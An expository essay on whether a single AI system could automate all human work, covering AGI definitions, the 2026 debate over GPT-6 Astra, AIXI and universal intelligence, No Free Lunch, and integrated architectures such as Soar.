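# Automating all human tasks with one system: what AGI programmes propose and what existing methods supply

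## What it means to automate every human task with one system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence. Most AI programs have each done one task, such as playing chess or translating text, and a group of engineers collected the data and chose the measure of success for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of tasks people can. According to a popular account in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, such a system would recognise photos and translate languages, which separate programs now do, and would also understand physics papers, manage electricity grids and "effortlessly succeed at everything else".

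Part of the promise of a system that can take on any task is that engineers would not have to start a new project for each one. A system that did ten thousand tasks because its builders had prepared a dataset for each would be useful, but it would still require separate work for every task.

### History of the aim

The aim of automating every human task with one system is about as old as AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, announced that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. They forecast that in a "visible future" the range of problems such machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). Most later definitions of AGI use some version of this criterion.

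By the end of the 1960s, according to Roitblat, most researchers had stopped trying to solve everything at once and had turned to particular problems, and then to those with economic value. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has spent his career on general systems, dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). He attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original goal, which several ambitious projects had failed to reach.

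Chess shows why the narrower approach worked. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Programmers found that they could reduce the game to a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, which they already had methods for. The resulting programs beat human players but could do nothing else. Roitblat describes chess as a well-structured problem, meaning one with a definite test for a solution and known sets of positions and moves. Many problems outside games have none of these. When AI succeeded on such problems, it was usually because a person had first found a well-structured problem within them, and somebody had to do that again for each new problem.

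Some researchers disliked this direction. Marvin Minsky, another founder, complained in 1990 that he knew of nobody building a machine that used three different representations of knowledge and switched between them (quoted in *Tumbug*, Atkins, 2024). Ron Brachman raised the same worry in his 2005 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (listed in AAAI, 2005). In the published version, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (Brachman, 2006), he called on the field to "reintegrate AI". He argued that components that are not intelligent in isolation can produce intelligent behaviour together, so the field needed to study systems integration and architecture, and needed large projects to bring its specialities back together.

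Unlike Brachman, who spoke from the centre of the profession, the people who took up the name AGI were mostly at its edge. Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from about 2002. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a community that had persisted through the 1990s, when funding and reputation were both low. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". They objected to the field's division of labour itself. Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued in 2006 that the mainstream worked on "domain-specific problems and solutions" when it should have been building general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources.

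### Three ways to get one system out of many techniques

Brachman and Wang both wanted generality but would have built it differently. Wang distinguishes three strategies in *Objective and Strategy*, and their differences matter when judging any candidate system.

A hybrid strategy develops individual functions first, using whatever theory suits each, and connects them afterwards. Wang cites Brachman's address as the argument for this strategy. The difficulty is making the parts compatible. If a team connects an existing speech recogniser to an existing planner, for example, the recogniser may output only its best guess at a sentence, while the planner also needs a measure of confidence in that guess, because nobody designed the two programs to work together. In the Emerj interview *putting the horse before the cart may lead the way*, Wang said such combinations fail "9.99 times out of 10",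 though he added that nobody has proved the approach impossible.

In an integrated strategy, designers start with the architecture, deciding what modules a mind needs and how they communicate, and then build each module to fit. Wang cites Goertzel as an example, and several groups have published whole-system designs of this kind. Problems arise earlier with this strategy, because designers must decide where one mental function ends and the next begins before they build the modules.

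A unified strategy starts with a single core technique and extends it step by step. Its weak point is that the core technique may not extend far enough. Wang chose this strategy, so his low opinion of the hybrid route comes from someone pursuing a competing approach.

Current general-purpose models do not fit neatly into any of the three strategies. Their developers use one learning procedure for text, computer code and images, which is close to the unified strategy, but also let the model call on other programs where it is weak, which is hybrid. Each system has to be assessed separately for how much the single procedure can do and how much the other programs contribute. Below, "unified method" means one learning procedure or model meant to cover all tasks, as opposed to a collection of separate systems.

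### What "every task" can mean

People who argue about AGI often disagree less about machines than about the phrase "everything people can do". It hides several choices.

One distinction is between performing tasks and learning to perform them. Voss (2002), an early essay from the AGI movement, calls for a system that can "autonomously acquire an extremely wide range of specific knowledge and skills". Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, likewise include the ability to generalise to "fundamentally new areas". On this view, the ability to learn matters more than the set of tasks a system can already do. A machine that matched a bright eighteen-year-old, who can learn nursing but has not yet done so, would be AGI in Voss's sense but of no use on a ward until somebody had trained it. A machine that could perform every nursing task on a list drawn up this year, but could never learn another,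 would be very useful there and would still fail Voss's test.

Definitions also differ on whether they include all work or only cognitive work. Many cover only what a person could do by thinking, reading, talking and typing, which leaves out most of what plumbers and cooks are paid to do and much of nursing.

Tasks differ from jobs. A task is a unit of work with an input, an output and some standard of success, such as calculating a drip rate. A job is a set of tasks plus the work that connects them, such as noticing which task is urgent, dropping one for another and answering for the result. A machine might do nine-tenths of the tasks in a nurse's job and the hospital might still need a nurse, because the remaining tenth comes up at unpredictable times and somebody has to be there to do it.

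The definition also depends on which people are meant, since no individual can do everything that people collectively can. "Human-level" is used both for a system with the range of one competent adult and for a system with the combined range of every profession, though these are very different machines. Some researchers argue that even people are not general in any strict sense. Range is also separate from level of skill. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate but general. Much recent discussion of AGI conflates the two and uses "general" to mean "better than humans".

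### OpenAI's definition and the DeepMind Institute's

The current argument about AGI relies mostly on two definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its goal in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, opened the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. The institute's launch essay uses "AGI" only for a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

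OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work, so a system could have large gaps and still qualify. DeepMind's definition covers "all" human cognitive faculties, so lacking one is enough to disqualify a system. OpenAI also requires the system to outperform people and to work with a high degree of autonomy, and DeepMind's definition contains neither condition. The Charter's wording seems to include physical work, since lifting patients and laying bricks are economically valuable, whereas DeepMind's word "cognitive" seems to exclude it.

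A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without meeting DeepMind's, or the reverse. If it outperformed professionals at most paid work but could not learn a new skill, it would meet only OpenAI's. If it had every human faculty at the level of an average adult, it would meet DeepMind's but probably not OpenAI's, because it would not outperform skilled workers at their own jobs.

Some reporters have paraphrased the Charter's "most" as "all", and others have added the word "cognitive", which excludes physical labour. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold for general intelligence would move whenever the labour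 market did. That is a defect in a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for automation, where the labour market is the subject.

### How a trained model works

A model, in machine learning, is a program that turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Large current models have many billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. The developers choose a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the model's output is, and then compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. They shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, each update is

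θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are word fragments or other small units, and learns to predict the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for 0.5. Developers can also code a patch of an image or a movement of a robot arm as tokens, which is one reason a single model can work across such different material. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network (layers of simple numerical units) that processes a sequence of tokens. Each layer updates the model's representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the parameters determine how much it takes from each.

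Roitblat bases an objection on this picture. He lists what people contribute to such a model: the training data, the architecture, the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of progress, the human feedback, the prompt and more. The machine, he says, contributes only the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. He concludes that these models cannot solve problems that need a new insight and have no published answer. That conclusion is now out of date. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. Roitblat's list is still useful as an inventory of the human effort that one system is supposed to replace. Machines are already taking over some of that effort. Fried also reports that Astra is the first OpenAI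 model whose training was supervised with significant help from other models.

### Six requirements

A system that could both learn and do all human work would have to meet at least six requirements. A hospital nurse's job illustrates each one.

1. It needs a common interface, a form in which one model can take in and put out everything the work involves. In a single hour a nurse reads a chart, listens to a complaint, looks at a wound and feels for a vein, and her outputs include speech, typed notes and movements of the hands.

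2. It needs joint training without loss. Learning one task must not damage another. If practice at writing gentle discharge letters made the system slightly worse at calculating doses, the hospital would be better off with two systems.

3. It needs a training signal for every task, meaning some way to tell a better attempt from a worse one. A dose calculation has a right answer that a computer can check. Calming a frightened patient before surgery has no answer key, and the evidence that it went well is slow and ambiguous.

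4. It needs transfer to unlisted tasks. A visitor collapses in the corridor, or the computers fail and the ward goes back to paper. No designer will have listed everything a nurse meets in a career, so what the system learned elsewhere has to carry over.

5. It needs to learn after deployment. When the ward buys a new infusion pump, a nurse can learn it in a morning, remember it next month and still operate the old one.

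6. It needs dependable action, physical action included. Getting a cannula into a vein once, in a demonstration, is a long way from doing it safely on every patient through a twelve-hour shift. If each action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred actions without one is about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it is about 90.

Some of the requirements make others harder to meet. For instance, a system that keeps changing its parameters after deployment has more chances to lose abilities it already had. Which requirements apply also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI covers only cognitive work, the physical half of the sixth requirement can be dropped. A fixed list of tasks would remove the need for the fourth and most of the fifth, but the builders would have to update the system every time the list changed.

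### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the goal had already been met. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their verdict that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent".

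Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes a standard for general intelligence based on the individual human being. It requires breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. Its proponents think people are wrong to demand that general intelligence be perfect or universal, since no person is either, or that it work the way a brain does. They don't think it needs a body either. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

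Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where an earlier study had found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans manage. They hold that the best models at the time had met the first two.

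Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reports that he tied the claim to the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he once expected. Astra also scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, compared with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous best model.

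It is unclear which definition Brockman was using. The Charter's is the official one, but he did not argue that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is the Charter's test. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, "a mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks the term has become marketing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same.

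The ARC-AGI-3 score is better evidence than the slogan, but of something narrower. Information Age reports that the foundation that runs the test described Astra as "meaningful progress" towards generalisation but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

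Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI and is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, called such declarations premature in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He uses DeepMind's definition, which current systems do not meet because of gaps in their abilities. The institute's launch essay acknowledges that these systems still fail at some basic tasks, but predicts that the gaps will close soon. In a summary on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg says he thinks Astra does not yet meet OpenAI's definition either. He still forecasts a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

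Brockman and Legg work for competitors, and each has a commercial reason for his view. Chen and colleagues do not, and their case is strong on their own definition, because a system with the cognitive breadth and depth of an educated adult deserves to be called generally intelligent if the adult does. Legg's remark about the Charter is a different sort of claim, because measuring how much paid work the models can do could settle it.

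But the definition on which the *Nature* argument depends also takes it some distance from the promise of automating every task. Its tiers of evidence include conversation, examinations and reasoning, but not acquiring a lasting skill at work or handling a patient. Chen and colleagues reasonably object that industry leaders expect perfect reliability and instant learning from machines, which nobody expects of a person. A hospital does, however, expect its nurses to learn to use a new pump by the end of the week and to insert a cannula successfully.

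## Whether a universal method is possible in principle

Two mathematical results seem to give opposite answers to whether any single method could learn every task, given unlimited time and computing power. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on average. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent that no other agent can beat on average across all the tasks a computer could simulate. Both results are correct, because Wolpert gives every possible task the same weight in the average, while Hutter gives simple tasks more weight.

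### A score for intelligence across all tasks

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A game of chess fits this form, and so does a shift on a ward, provided somebody can say how much reward each outcome earns. The score of an agent is

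Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment. It takes the same history and gives the probability of each observation and reward that could come next. The rewards define success, so each μ includes a task as well as a setting.
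- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
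- Υ (upsilon) is the score.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, an answer nobody would choose on an intelligence test.

The formula ranks some simple machines sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. They note that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so a person's score may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms.

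The score has a serious weakness as a measure of the ability to do human work. A hospital ward would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so its weight is close to zero, and an agent could fail completely at nursing and lose almost none of its score. Economists and statisticians might also object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weighting.

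### How AIXI works

The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's, which he named AIXI. It repeats four steps.

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what just happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule.
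3. For each action open to it, it works through all the futures that could follow, assuming that it will go on choosing well, and averages the total reward over all the hypotheses by weight.
4. It takes the action with the highest average, and begins again at step 2.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which comes up half the time. Suppose both coins land heads six times in a row. Fair coins would do that with a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 2^(−12), while rigged coins that always land heads would be certain to do it. If the rigged game took 12 more bits to describe than the fair one, AIXI would now give the two hypotheses equal weight and would already have switched to guessing two heads.

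AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the average at step 3 already includes the expected benefit of any useful information an unfamiliar action could reveal.

But nobody can build AIXI either. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to check all the shorter ones. Some of those never stop running, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, working through all the possible futures would be practically infeasible. AIXI shows that a universal learner is mathematically coherent, but leaves open whether a machine with finite computing resources can approximate one.

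### Why a bad prior can ruin AIXI

AIXI's starting weights, its prior, depend on the reference computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, and adds only a limited number of mistakes. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to have little effect on highly intelligent agents too, as long as the reference computer was simple.

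Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any fixed routine a computer can follow, however poor, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. This "dogmatic prior" gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but pays zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. In one version that environment has about 91 per cent of the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of at most 0.09 from doing anything else. It therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience never corrects the mistake, because an agent that follows the routine sees the same events whether or not the penalty is real.

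If the routine predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half right. With some reference computers, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible intelligence score. An earlier argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards its choices and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its merits depend on the reference computer.

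Leike and Hutter accept that their bad priors are unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The difficulty behind their result, which also affects ordinary machines, is that an agent sees only the results of what it did, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference computer is used. BayesExp achieves this by taking actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which no hospital would let a trainee do to learn about drug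 doses.

### What DeepMind takes from the theory

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses Legg and Hutter's score to rank future systems. Its authors are researchers at Google DeepMind and include Legg and Hutter, so the report is not an independent endorsement. AGI is at the lower end, defined as roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is above it and exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AIXI is the upper limit. The authors say they do not use the score literally, and they give no value of Υ for a person or a language model.

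Genewein and colleagues also connect AIXI with the way companies now build models. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words need fewer bits. They argue that training a huge model to predict internet text is a limited approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and that the approximation improves with scale. Adding planning and search would give a system of the same general form as AIXI. They consider this a reason to think that current methods could go a long way, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. The theory does not specify how much computing power a given level of ability would need, and brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

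They note that a specialised algorithm may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set widens towards all computable tasks. The same point applies to any choice between a general method and a specialised one. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the set to tasks of present or future human interest, which would suit automation better, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

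### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner classifies 50 per cent of unseen examples correctly on average across all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes. This result is one of the No Free Lunch theorems.

A lamp with two switches shows why. A learner has seen three of the four possible inputs. The lamp was dark with both switches off and lit with either one on alone. The learner must predict what happens with both on. Sixteen functions assign "dark" or "lit" to the four inputs, and the three observations rule out all but two.

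| Switches on | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | dark | lit | lit | dark |
| Function B | dark | lit | lit | lit |

A learner that predicts "dark" is right if A is true, and one that predicts "lit" is right if B is true. If A and B are equally likely, each learner is right half the time, and so is one that flips a coin. More data doesn't help. With ten inputs still unseen, 1,024 functions fit everything observed so far, and half of them give "lit" for any given unseen input.

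An electrician would still do better than chance, because they know that some wirings are more common than others. Switches at the top and bottom of a staircase are usually wired like function A, so that either one can turn the lamp off. The theorem excludes this kind of knowledge by counting every function equally.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems as a whole resemble the electrician's. A dataset picked uniformly at random almost certainly has no pattern. The chance that a program could shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is at most about one in half a million. Real datasets are much easier to compress. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of photographs and tables. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, recording that label takes only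 about 0.15 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a blind choice among ten labels. Even with the size of the network included, the total for most of the datasets was far below what random labels would need.

A general learner also needs a bias towards the kind of pattern found in real data. To test for one, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from the tables even though the data have no spatial structure, and the researchers proved error bounds that accounted for most of their performance. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigns much higher probability to number sequences with simple rules. Untrained language models with random parameters show the same bias, which is a mild, practical version of the one AIXI has by definition.

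Given this evidence, the No Free Lunch theorem does not prove that each kind of task needs its own learner. The evidence gives weaker support to the idea that one system could do everything, because it comes from datasets people already thought worth collecting, and a network built for photographs that learns something about airline delays may still do worse than a method designed for tables.

### LeCun's case against generality

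Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long a leading AI researcher at Meta, thinks the whole goal is a mistake. He and three co-authors make the case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people only seem general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him, so they argue that people are bad at chess by any standard that does not start from human ability.

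Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is about resources. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, and a rival that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. For the same conclusion, they cite the No Free Lunch theorem and results showing that planning in arbitrary environments becomes intractable in the worst case. They therefore reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. Definitions modelled on human abilities are feasible, but Goldfeder and colleagues call them inconsistent because these definitions apply the word "general" to abilities that are not general.

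They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills. LeCun has since applied a similar standard to today's language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that these models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

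Speed of adaptation is worth measuring, and a fixed list of skills misses it, but somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to measure it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful. They fault OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but so would testing a claim that a system can learn to beat people at any human task. Goldfeder and colleagues also set a more ambitious goal than most definitions of AGI do. They require that a system be able to learn to do everything, though not that it be able to do everything at once.

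### Hassabis's reply

The argument began in public before the paper appeared. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes how, in December 2025, LeCun attacked the concept on a podcast and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must in practice specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything computable given enough time and memory. Hassabis said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so their architectures could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

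Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in this sense. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's theoretical point is weak because it applies to too many things. An ordinary laptop with enough extra memory is a Turing machine in the same sense, and it learns nothing until somebody installs a program that can learn. A machine that can run every program still has to find the right one for each task, and no one can run AIXI's ideal search for it. Hassabis's argument from chess is stronger. When LeCun asks how well people play, Hassabis replies that it is amazing they invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These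 inventions are evidence of transfer well beyond the tasks that shaped the brain. Goldfeder and colleagues limit human adaptation to the range of tasks people evolved to address, which does not explain this transfer well.

Their own argument from finite energy assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that effort spent on one doesn't help with the others. Human work consists of a finite number of tasks at any given time, and they overlap heavily. Learning to read, for example, helps prepare a child for almost every profession. The argument does show that no system can be competent at everything computable, but Hassabis had already conceded this.

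For automation, the important question is whether one system can cover the range of human work as well as a set of specialists could, not whether that range deserves the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match the best specialist at either task, unless it contained specialised parts. As evidence, they cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that achieved dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem, and negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. Experiments can test their claim because it concerns particular tasks and models.

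### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A method might be possible in principle but take longer than the age of the universe to run. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved something like this about AGI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and free use of any learning method, present or future. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that responds to new situations as a person might.

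Ingenia's program has to choose a human-like response only slightly more often than chance, and the learning method doesn't have to produce such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that meeting even this extremely low standard is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow disproportionately as situations become more complex.

They prove this by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting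 program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it failed repeatedly, almost certainly none would. Ingenia could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They add that building the mind piece by piece cannot avoid the problem, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

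Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where Ingenia feeds in the puzzle's strings. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle can use any data source that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unlike any human behaviour, and the contradiction follows only if the method works on all of them. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown that no efficient method learns from arbitrary data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

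Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, it would also work for other tasks. Every step would still hold if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same steps would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles, when many puzzles in that class have a special structure that makes them easy.

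Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe that structure mathematically and show that no learner could exploit it, even one whose bias happens to suit it. One possible route is to use tasks in which people follow procedures designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that nobody would expect a learner to predict the result without the key, so failure would be weak evidence about ordinary abilities. He does not claim a proof that human behaviour is efficiently learnable. No one has one, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that AGI is not mathematically inevitable.

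Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that a universal method is impossible, but on the grounds that people and the surroundings they act in are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture. They add that many of these systems are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that past averages don't reliably predict the future. They dismiss rising test scores as counterevidence, partly because test questions leak into training data. Leakage is a real problem for benchmarks, but it cannot explain new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's models constructed in 2026, and no training set contained the answer.

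Tasks also require less modelling than the argument about complex systems assumes. A pocket calculator does a bookkeeper's sums without any model of the bookkeeper. Nurses use rough expectations and frequent checks to look after patients whose bodies no equation fully describes, on wards where conditions may change from week to week. If people can work competently without an exact model of their surroundings, the lack of one is not enough to show that a machine cannot.

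## Plans that specify a whole intelligent system

Nobody can run AIXI, so the theory of universal learners leaves open how to design a machine that people could build. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, distinguished two approaches in *AI-GAs* (2019). In what he called the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. In the other, they write an algorithm that searches for the design. Clune thought the search would probably produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain and wanted the field to pursue both.

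Clune argued that most researchers were on the manual path and had given little thought to how to assemble the components. A typical paper introduces or refines one component, and his own partial list runs to several dozen. They can be connected in very many ways, and a version that works well with some components may work badly with others. With twenty components and three versions of each, a team would face about 3.5 billion combinations before deciding how to connect them. When the finished machine failed, engineers would struggle to tell which part to change. Notable attempts up to 2019 had combined roughly six to thirteen components, and Clune thought the full job might need something like the Apollo programme.

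A few groups have started from the assembly problem and published plans for a complete system, an approach Wang calls integrated. Soar, OpenCog Hyperon and LeCun's modular agent are three such plans, and they divide the mind in quite different ways.

### Soar

Allen Newell, who in 1958 had forecast machines with the range of the human mind, later tried to specify one. He, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures in which only the knowledge changes from task to task. *Score* (2023) describes Soar as a theory meant to explain cognition across a wide range of tasks.

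Soar has a working memory, which holds the current situation and goal as a graph of linked facts, and three long-term memories: procedural memory for if-then rules about what to do, semantic memory for general facts, and episodic memory for snapshots of past situations. In each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires, and either adds an inference or proposes an action, called an operator. When no more rules can fire, the system chooses one operator and applies it, which changes the working memory and starts the next cycle.

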